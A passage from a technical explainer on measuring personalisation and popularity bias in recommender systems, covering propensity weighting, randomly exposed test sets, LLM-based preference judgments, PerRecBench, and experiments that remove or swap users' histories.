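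$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\text{recorded items}} \frac{c(i)}{P(i)},$$

where L is the number of items the user would like and c(i) is the credit for the item's place in the ranking, such as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The final score is the average over users.

In the two-film example from the second section, 80% of people had come across film A and 10% had come across film B. Each of A's 240 records therefore counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, people, for a total of 300. Each of B's 60 records counts as ten people, for a total of 600. These are the true numbers of people who would like each film. Weighting each item equally would treat the two films as equally appealing.

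Nobody knows L in practice, so Yang and colleagues replace it with the sum of the weights 1/P(i). This self-normalised version is slightly biased but varies less from sample to sample.

Variance is still a problem for rarely seen items. If 600 people would like a film but only 1% of people have come across it, the film has about six records, and each one adds 100 people to the estimate. The standard deviation is about 244 people, compared with 73 for film B and 9 for film A. A film that nobody has come across has no records to weight. *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) says that the method fails whenever a user had no chance of encountering an item. It also notes that earlier studies used randomly collected ratings to estimate propensities, and researchers who have enough of those ratings could test on them directly.

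Yang and colleagues had no record of what people were shown, so they estimated propensities from popularity. They assumed that a service shows an item in proportion to its number of records n raised to a power γ, and that users interact with everything they like among the items they see. It follows that

$$P(i) \propto n^{(\gamma+1)/2}.$$

They estimated γ at between 1.55 and 3.07 by checking how often four trained recommenders listed items of different popularity. The exponent is then about 1.3 to 2.0, which penalises popular items more than giving every item equal weight would. An exponent that high implies that items with more records appeal to fewer people, which is hard to believe of most catalogues.

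No formula based only on counts can be right for every item, because a film's 240 records may come from 80% exposure and 30% appeal, or from 30% exposure and 80% appeal. Each record should count as 1.25 people in the first case and 3.3 in the second, but a count-based formula gives it the same weight in both cases.

Even so, the correction brought scores closer to the truth in a test on Yahoo music ratings. The researchers scored four models on songs that users had chosen, then compared the results with scores on songs that Yahoo had picked at random. The correction reduced the average error in AUC from about 0.15 to 0.10, and in recall from about 0.39 to 0.26. Before the correction, the four models had almost the same AUC error, between 0.147 and 0.152. The experiment therefore shows that the correction makes scores more accurate, but gives little evidence on whether it helps to pick the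 best model.

### How strong should the penalty be?

The live tests by Kasalický and colleagues, described in the second section, address that question. Each of the five services ran its five versions of the algorithm for 18 days. A recommendation counted as a success if the user interacted with at least one of the suggested items within ten minutes.

The researchers then checked which version won offline under 21 values of β from 0 to 1 and 14 list lengths. They also compared two ways of hiding the target, one of which gave the model only the user's earlier interactions. The offline winner matched the live winner most often, in 34.3% of comparisons, with β at 0.30 and only earlier interactions as input. With ordinary recall, it matched in 12.9%.

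Those percentages correspond to 9 and 24 out of 70 comparisons (five services times 14 list lengths). The 70 comparisons are far from independent because there were only five live winners. The researchers also picked the best of 42 settings, and some of the improvement came from respecting time. The results favour a mild penalty over none, but 0.30 may not be right for another service.

With a β of 0.30, model X still ranks above model Y in the nine-item shop. This is consistent with the result from Kasalický and colleagues, who looked for the score that best predicts clicks. A recommender can get clicks by showing people popular things, so the best β for predicting clicks may be too low for detecting personalisation.

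### Users with mainstream taste

One objection to these corrections is that they are unfair to people who like popular things, whose taste is as real as anyone else's. Item A's 60 buyers are 60% of the shop's customers, but they account for only 11% of the score when each item has equal weight. Model Y wins on that score even though it recommends something other than A to 35 of them. A shop that chose its recommender by this score would serve most of its customers worse.

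The objection holds for choosing a product. Steck's experiments, which included a user study, suggested that people appreciate at most a small tilt towards less popular items. But the equal-weight score is more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether a model can tell customers apart. Publishing it next to the ordinary score would show that model Y is better at this and that model X correctly predicts purchases for more customers.

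Another response is to compare each user's recommendations with that user's own history. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021) divides items into very popular, fairly popular and niche. Its measure, User Popularity Deviation, compares the mix of these groups in a user's history with the mix in the recommendations, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 for identical mixes and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If a user's history is 30% very popular, 20% fairly popular and 50% niche, and the recommendations are 70%, 30% and 0%, the divergence is 0.32. If a user's history contains only very popular items, recommending only very popular items gives a divergence of 0.

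On MovieLens-1M, reordering an algorithm's recommendations to match each user's mix of popular and obscure items reduced the average deviation from 0.368 to 0.152, but also lowered precision from 0.327 to 0.289. Part of the drop in precision may come from the test itself, since ordinary precision rewards popular recommendations. A matching mix is still weak evidence of personalisation because, as Abdollahpouri and colleagues note, a documentary and a film noir can be equally obscure, and a user may want only one of them.

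The results also depend on how researchers decide who is mainstream. *BiCoRec* (2025) sorts users by whether the last item in their record is popular. SASRec's recall over the first ten items was 0.0485 for users in the popular group and 0.003 for those in the niche group. But the last item is usually the target in such a test, so the comparison shows that popular targets are easier to find. A fan of obscure films whose last film was a blockbuster would count as mainstream. Grouping users by their whole history, as Abdollahpouri and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

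### Letting chance decide what people rate

Researchers don't have to guess which items people were shown if they control what is shown. Some studies, such as *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026), use test sets in which people rated either randomly assigned items or nearly all the items. Three such datasets are commonly used.

| Dataset | Ordinary data for training | Test data |
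|---|---|---|
| Yahoo R3 (songs) | Over 300,000 ratings by 15,400 users | 5,400 users rated 10 random songs each |
| Coat (clothing) | 290 users rated 24 coats of their choice | The same users rated 16 random coats each |
| KuaiRec (short videos) | An ordinary, sparse viewing log | 1,411 users watched nearly all of 3,327 videos |

These datasets are small and cover few kinds of product. Researchers also learn little about many users from random items. Yang and colleagues kept only the Yahoo users with at least two liked songs in the training data and both a liked and a disliked song in the test data, which left 2,296 of the 5,400.

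KuaiRec avoids that problem by covering almost every combination of user and video, but its 3,327 videos are not a random sample of the catalogue, so researchers rank only those. Researchers must also choose what counts as liking a video. *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2025) counts a video as liked if the user watched it for more than twice its length. This may favour very short clips, which are easy to leave on repeat.

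Random exposure also leaves differences in quality untouched, so tests on these datasets still need a no-history baseline.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

Asking thousands of people to rate random items is expensive. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) used a language model, Llama 4 Scout, instead. They collected the top 100 recommendations from each of 31 recommenders for 500 users. Where a user had not rated a recommended item, the model judged whether the user would like it, based on the user's rating history, a profile the model had written from that history, or both.

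On MovieLens films that users had already rated, the model's ratings were off by 0.6 to 1.1 stars on average. The order of the 31 recommenders hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92. But users chose those films themselves, so these results may be weak evidence about films they never came across.

To test whether the new judgments reduced the advantage of popular items, the researchers calculated tau between two rankings of the recommenders, one by accuracy and one by the average popularity of their recommendations. On MovieLens, filling the gaps with these judgments lowered tau by about 0.2 when the model was given both profile and history, and by 0.12 to 0.15 when it was given only the profile. When it was given only the history, tau changed by between −0.09 and +0.04. Otero and Parapar suggest that famous titles in a history may lead the model to rate famous candidates highly.

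On Goodbooks, a collection of 10,000 well-known books, tau rose in seven of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.18. Nearly every gap there involves a popular book, so filling the gaps mostly adds evidence in favour of popular books.

A weaker link with popularity doesn't prove that the judgments are right, because random judgments would weaken it too. Asking some of the 500 users about films they had not rated would have tested the judgments, but this was not done. The method also relies on the language model to tell one user's taste from another's, and there is direct evidence on how well models do that.

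### Ranking people by their liking for one item

Tan and colleagues built PerRecBench because a correctly predicted star rating may reflect only how generously the user rates or how good the item is. Simple averages capture both at least as well as language models do.

More information about the user doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) found that eight language models predicted ratings better when they could read the user's past reviews. Those reviews may reveal what the user likes, but they also show how generously the user rates.

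PerRecBench removes both influences. Instead of ranking items for one user, the model ranks several users by how much they liked the same item. Everyone in a group bought the item at about the same time, so its quality is the same for all of them. To remove generosity, Tan and colleagues subtract each user's average rating:

$$\text{relative rating} = \text{rating of this item} - \text{user's average rating}.$$

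Suppose three people bought the same toaster.

| User | Average rating | Rating of the toaster | Relative rating | True place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.8 | 5 | +0.2 | 2 |
| Ben | 3.0 | 4 | +1.0 | 1 |
| Cal | 4.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 3 |

Ana gave the most stars, but Ben liked the toaster most by his own standards. The benchmark scores a predicted order with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

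If a model predicts the order Ben, Cal, Ana, it correctly puts Ben above both others but wrongly puts Cal above Ana. Two pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is 1/3, compared with an average of 0 for random guessing.

The benchmark has 200 groups of two users, 200 of three and 200 of four, drawn from Amazon reviews of books, clothing, kitchenware and electronics. Every user had more than 20 earlier ratings, and the relative ratings within a group differ by more than 0.6 stars. Tan and colleagues asked 19 language models for the order in three ways. They gave the models a written profile of each user and the four past ratings most relevant to the item. The table gives the average tau over the 19 models.

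| Task for the model | Groups of two | Groups of three | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict each user's stars separately | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Compare two users at a time | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Rank the whole group at once | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Averaged over all nine settings, individual models scored between 0.02 and 0.18. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, and its 0.18 corresponds to ordering about 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Guessing would give an average within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time. The best models therefore used some information about the users, while those that scored 0.02 to 0.05 may have been guessing.

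Larger groups don't lower tau by themselves, because a model that orders every pair correctly with the same probability has the same expected tau in groups of any size. The drop from groups of two to groups of three is therefore unexplained. Quoting only the result for groups of two would make the models look much better.

Tan and colleagues also varied the prompts and found only a weak correlation between tau and accuracy at predicting star ratings. One published prompting method predicted star ratings moderately well but consistently ranked users less accurately than guessing would. Written profiles helped. Without them, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

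Subtracting each person's average rating may create a new shortcut. If three people with averages of 4.8, 4.0 and 3.2 all give a good kettle five stars, the harshest rater has the highest relative rating. A program could get this order right by ranking people from harshest to most generous, without knowing their taste in kettles. In the toaster example, the same rule gives the order Ben, Cal, Ana, which has a tau of 1/3. The benchmark needs either this rule as a baseline or groups of users with similar averages.

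Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is small and may favour popular items, because it requires several active reviewers to have bought the same item within a short time. All 19 models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A more recent experiment used small models. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, gave Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 each user's 24 past ratings and had them predict ratings of new items, for 200 users of Coat and 200 of MovieLens. On MovieLens, both models had larger errors than a program that always predicted the user's median rating, although such a program cannot rank items at all. Gupta also measured how often the predictions put two of a user's items in the right order. Converted to Kendall's tau, the results are:

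| Method | Coat | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| User's median rating | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ridge regression on the user's 24 ratings | 0.27 | 0.12 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with PerRecBench's because they come from ranking items for one user, so item quality can still raise the scores. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, used only the user's own ratings and basic item features, such as a film's genres. It still ranked items better than either language model, so the histories contained useful information that the language models missed.

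## What happens when the history is removed or replaced with another user's?

Gupta's ridge regression showed that 24 ratings can hold information that a language model misses. The regression didn't measure how much of a history the language model does use. Researchers can measure that by changing the history and keeping everything else the same.

### Three conditions

The full test runs every query three times with the same model, request and candidates: once with the user's own history, once with no history and once with another user's. The three scores are related by

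$$\text{own} - \text{other} = (\text{own} - \text{none}) + (\text{none} - \text{other}).$$

The left side, the drop in score after a history swap, equals the gain from the user's own history plus the harm from using another user's history. If the other user's history helps, the harm is negative. The Hit@1 scores of three invented models show why all three runs are necessary.

| Model | No history | Another user's | Own | Gain from history | Drop after swap |
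|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

Model P benefits only from the user's own history. Model Q benefits equally from anyone's, perhaps because any list of past purchases shows what the shop's customers tend to buy. Model R does no better with the user's own history than with none, but it does worse with another user's. For example, a parent might ask for football boots in a child's size 2. The request is clear without any history, and the parent's past orders of school shoes are consistent with it. If the researchers swap in a keen hiker's history, model R may recommend boots for adults.

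A researcher who only swapped histories would conclude that R personalises as much as P, and one who only removed them could not tell P from Q. R's drop proves that its recommendations depend on the history, but not that the history makes them more accurate.

Irrelevant evidence lowered ranking scores in a related experiment. In *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?*, Chen and Li (2026) had six small language models rank eight equally popular candidates for 3,426 people, using data on films, musical instruments, short videos and music. With only the person's history, the average NDCG@5 was 0.456. Adding the number of similar users who had chosen each candidate raised it to 0.523. When the counts came from equally active random users instead, the score was 0.423, lower than with the history alone. A third of the 0.100 difference between real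 and random evidence therefore arose because the random evidence made the rankings worse. The researchers replaced the evidence from other users and kept the person's own history, but the same arithmetic applies to a history swap.

Some tests include only two of the three conditions. In the *ReRec* test, where all the candidates satisfy the request, adding the history improved the results, which rules out model R. But the test didn't include a swap with another user's history, so the improvement fits both model P and model Q.

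### Shopping with and without a history

APeB, the benchmark of products that shoppers viewed or bought, has been run under all three conditions. In the main test, Yang and colleagues gave language models up to 60 past records per shopper, mostly from the same product category as the request. The table shows Hit@1 as a percentage.

| Model | Vague request, no history | Vague request, own history | Refined request, no history | Refined request, own history |
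|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSAR | 14.1 | 25.9 | 18.3 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 22.7 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 37.4 |

Both language models gained more from the history on refined requests than on vague ones, even though a history should matter most when the request gives little detail. GPT-5.2 gained 4.0 points on refined requests and 1.8 on vague ones. A model may need a detail such as "long-sleeved top" to identify which past purchases are relevant.

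UniSAR's gain of 11.8 points on vague requests may be partly an artefact. If the researchers hid the histories only at test time, UniSAR's no-history score is probably too low, as with the news-article model in the first section. Language models often work from prompts without a history, so this problem probably affects them less.

Adding a history can also lower a score. One of the simpler methods ranks candidates by how closely their text embeddings match the request's embedding. With OpenAI's embeddings, adding the history to the request reduced Hit@1 from 15.1% to 13.9%.

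Yang and colleagues also tested "shuffled" histories on 500 sessions with vague requests.

| Model | No history | Shuffled history | Own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 20.5% | 22.7% |

A shuffled history appears to be slightly worse than none, but the paper doesn't define "shuffled". It labels the test "assignment", which suggests that the researchers reassigned histories among shoppers. If they only changed the order of each shopper's records, the result would be surprising, because a list of 60 records in the wrong order still shows what someone buys.

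The scores may also come from different samples. The no-history scores appear to come from all 5,648 sessions and the shuffled ones from 500. The own-history scores are the same to one decimal place in both experiments, so they may also come from the full set. With 500 sessions, a score of 22% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, which is more than either model lost. The result is in the expected direction but is weak evidence.

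The pairwise test, in which the model chooses between the purchased product and one viewed alternative, is clearer. For the swap, the researchers replaced each shopper's history with one of the same length from a different shopper, again on 500 sessions.

| Model | No history | Another shopper's | Own | Gain from history | Harm from false history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 67.7% | 79.3% | 11.0 | 0.6 |
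| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 10.4 | 0.6 |

All three models behave much like model P. GPT-5.2's score drops by 15.0 points when the user's history is swapped for a stranger's, and 12.3 of those points are a real gain from having the user's own history. The other two models did almost equally well with a stranger's history and with none. The researchers ran the test partly to check for memorisation, since a model that had only memorised which products go with which searches would do equally well with any history.

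### Why the two measures disagree

Giving GPT-5.2 a history raises its pairwise accuracy by 12.3 points but its Hit@1 by only 1.8. Some of this difference arises because Hit@1 counts only whether the purchased product ranks first. If that product moves from eighth to fourth among 14 candidates, it ranks above ten of the other 13 instead of six, so pairwise accuracy rises from 46% to 77% while Hit@1 stays at 0.

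A simple model shows how much this could explain. Assume that the scores a recommender gives to the alternatives follow a bell curve, and that the purchased product's score follows the same curve shifted up by d standard deviations. With 13 rivals,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{Hit@1} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{13}\,dx,$$

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. GPT-5.2's pairwise accuracy without the history, 70.8%, corresponds to a d of 0.77 and a Hit@1 of about 22%. The actual figure was 23.8%, so the two measures agree well. With the history, 83.1% corresponds to a d of 1.36 and a Hit@1 of about 40%, but the actual figure was 25.6%. The number of rivals therefore can't account for the whole difference.

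A likely reason is that the Hit@1 prompts listed only each product's title and price, while the pairwise prompts apparently included full details such as materials and ingredients. A history of buying fragrance-free creams is little use if the prompt doesn't show which candidates are fragrance-free.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this explanation. They had GPT-5.2 turn each history into an explicit list of preferences, without seeing the candidates, and then used the list in place of the history. GPT-5.2's Hit@1 barely changed, from 25.4% to 25.3%, so a clearer statement of the shopper's preferences was not what it lacked. (Qwen3-235B did improve, from 22.9% to 24.8%.)

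However, a GPT-5.2 agent that could look up product details reached only 26.2% on vague requests. This result is inconclusive because, across the models tested, about 86% of such runs stopped after one round of reasoning and searching, so the agents may not have found the details they needed. Comparing two products may also be easier than ranking 14. Repeating the pairwise test with only titles and prices would show how much the details matter.

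### When a similar person's history does the most harm

On Change My View, training on an author's history improved predictions of which replies would persuade that author, but the gain might have come from learning what persuades people on the forum in general. The full system in *PRIME* stores each author's history as a written profile and a small set of trained weights, and it reasons in writing before it ranks the replies. In an experiment that bears on this question, the researchers ran each author's queries with another author's profile and weights, which they chose by how similar the two authors' posts were.

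Both models in this test did best with the right author's data. Replacing it with the most similar author's data lowered the scores most, and they partly recovered as the replacements became less similar. With data from very different authors, the system still beat the baseline that used no history.

So some of the system's advantage does not come from personalisation. With Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the full system raised the average of four ranking scores from 26.6 to 34.1, and some of that rise would probably remain if each user's history were replaced with another user's. *PRIME* attributes this remaining advantage to the written reasoning. It may also come from training on replies that persuaded other forum members.

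The researchers think similar authors did more harm because the system learns precisely which replies persuade one person, and two people who post about the same subjects may find different replies persuasive. Data from a similar author look relevant, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences, whereas it falls back on general knowledge when the data come from a very different author and look irrelevant.

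This is plausible, since two people who both post about taxes may want opposite things. But collaborative filtering assumes that similar users are a good guide to one another, and evidence from similar users helped in Chen and Li's experiment. Chen and Li measured similarity by what people had chosen, while *PRIME* used what people had written. When the *PRIME* researchers added the replies that had changed each user's mind, the pattern hardly changed. That counts somewhat against the idea that the measure captured subject matter but missed what persuades people, although the text of a reply also largely reflects its subject.

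Chance could also explain the low "most similar" score. The benchmark has 133 queries by 41 authors. The "most similar" score uses one replacement per query, while each of the other scores averages two, so it is the noisiest of the four and the most likely to be extreme by chance. A few authors who write about many subjects may also be the nearest match for many of the others. If the weights trained on one such author happened to be poor, they would lower the "most similar" score on many queries.

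Running every query with each of the 40 other authors' data would take 5,320 combinations. It would show whether similarity still does harm after accounting for some authors' data being worse for everyone. The researchers could also check whether the model is more confident in its wrong answers when the replacement is similar. The finding that the right author's data work best doesn't depend on these results.

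### How much history is enough?

*Less is More* (Chauhan and Venkateswarlu, 2026) tested whether a longer history improves predictions, using four language models and 50 buyers of office products. Each model predicted a buyer's next purchase from their latest 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50 purchases. The average score was 0.19 with five purchases and 0.18 with 50, and no model's score changed significantly between the two, although the longer prompts contained about eight times as much text.

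The test included no run without a history, so the flat result could mean either that five purchases are enough or that the models would have done equally well with none. The score is also loose. It combines word overlap between the prediction and the real product's description with a check that the category matches, so a guess of "ballpoint pens" can earn credit without any knowledge of the buyer.

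Fifty users are too few to find a small effect. The standard deviation of scores across users was about 0.10. If the change in each user's score varied as much, the margin of error would be about 0.03, or 15% of the average score. GPT-5.2's gain on vague requests in APeB was only 7.6% of its no-history score, which this test could easily have missed. The users were also unusual, because only 189 of the 89,489 people in the dataset had bought enough office products to qualify.

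APeB does include a run without a history, and there the length mattered more when the request was clear.

| Records in the prompt | GPT-5.2, vague | GPT-5.2, refined | Qwen3-235B, vague | Qwen3-235B, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.8% | 33.4% | 21.2% | 30.4% |
| 6 | 24.7% | 35.2% | 21.6% | 33.1% |
| 60 | 25.6% | 37.4% | 22.7% | 35.8% |

On refined requests, six records gave about half the gain that 60 did. In a smaller test on vague requests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.4 points lower with 240 records than with 60, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.8 points lower, but differences that small could be noise.

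### Removing one event at a time

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Misleads*, studied which parts of a history matter on a large content platform, where the model receives a request and the user's last 30 interactions. Using fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they hid about 48,000 past events one at a time, from 1,600 requests, and recorded how much the prediction changed and whether the target's score rose or fell.

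The event that most influenced the prediction was hardly more likely than a random one to support the target. The difference was 0.24 percentage points for Llama and 0.42 for Gemma, neither distinguishable from zero. An event can therefore strongly change the recommendations without improving them.

Raising the target's score may not be enough to move it into the top ten either. For requests where the target had missed the top ten, the researchers deleted the event whose removal raised the target's score most. In 12% of these cases for Llama and 17% for Gemma, the score of a competing item near tenth place rose even more. Only 1.1% of the targets for Llama and 1.5% for Gemma entered the top ten.

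Removing one item at a time can make a history look less important than it is. If someone has watched five videos about sourdough, removing one changes little because the other four provide the same information. Removing all five might change the recommendations completely.

Yin and colleagues also trained models without histories, and these scored slightly higher than models trained and tested with them. Recall over the first ten items was 6.98% against 6.90% for Llama, and 8.11% against 7.95% for Gemma. Histories still helped on some requests. When a request named a category and all the past items the researchers could classify belonged to it, histories raised recall by 0.42 points for Llama and 0.55 for Gemma. When at least half of those items fell outside the category, histories lowered recall by 0.19 and 0.24 points. About 84% of the requests that named a category were in this second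 group, so an average difference near zero can combine gains on some requests with losses on others.

### Copying from the history

A recommender can pass a swap test by copying items from the user's history. Suppose a grocery shop has 100 test purchases, 60 of items the customer has bought before and 40 of items new to them. One recommender follows a simple rule and suggests whatever each customer has bought most often. Another tries to work out the customer's taste.

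| Recommender | Found among 60 repeats | Found among 40 new items | Hit@1, own history | Hit@1, another's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Taste model | 24 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The copying rule has the higher score and the larger drop after a swap. It does personalise by the definition in the first section, and it may be enough for a shop that wants to remind people to buy milk. But it can't recommend anything new, and neither the gain from history nor the swap shows this.

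One option is to report results for repeats and new items separately. Another is to allow only new items as targets, as Chen and Li did for videos and music. The choice of negatives also matters, because when the target is a repeat and every negative is new to the user, a model can identify the target just by picking the one familiar item.

Partial copying is harder to rule out. Someone who always buys the same brand of coffee may choose a new blend from that brand, and a model can find it by matching the brand name. It is debatable whether that counts as modelling the customer's taste. Researchers could remove the brand from the history and see whether the model can still find the blend using the customer's other purchases.

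### Learning the group instead of the person

A history may reveal little beyond a user's age, language or region. If a Portuguese speaker's history contains only Portuguese films, a model can rule out most of the catalogue without learning which Portuguese films the user enjoys. Replacing that history with a random user's would probably change the language and sharply lower the score.

A closer match between the two users helps to separate these effects. Imagine a clothes shop with these results:

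| History given to the model | Hit@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Random customer's | 0.17 |
| Customer of the same sex, size and country | 0.28 |
| Own | 0.32 |

The random swap lowers the score by 0.15, but the matched swap lowers it by only 0.04. The customer's own history adds 0.12 to the score, and a matched stranger's history adds 0.08. The shop might get much of that benefit from three questions on a sign-up form.

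Yin and colleagues used real data to test the effect of replacing a user's history with another user's. They matched the two histories on length and rough mix of broad categories, and chose replacements from users who had made the same kind of request. They picked the replacements without looking at the targets and averaged the results over three replacements per request. On requests that didn't conflict with the user's history, the swap lowered recall by 0.25 points for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma.

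The user's own history had added 0.42 and 0.55 points on those requests, compared with models trained without histories. About 40% of the gain therefore remained when the history came from another, similar user. This is a rough estimate, because such requests make up about 1% of the test set and the no-history scores come from separately trained models.

Replacing a user's history with one that is too similar can hide real personalisation. If both users love the same obscure crime writer, the replacement history contains much of the same information about taste, so the score will hardly change even if the model captures that taste perfectly.
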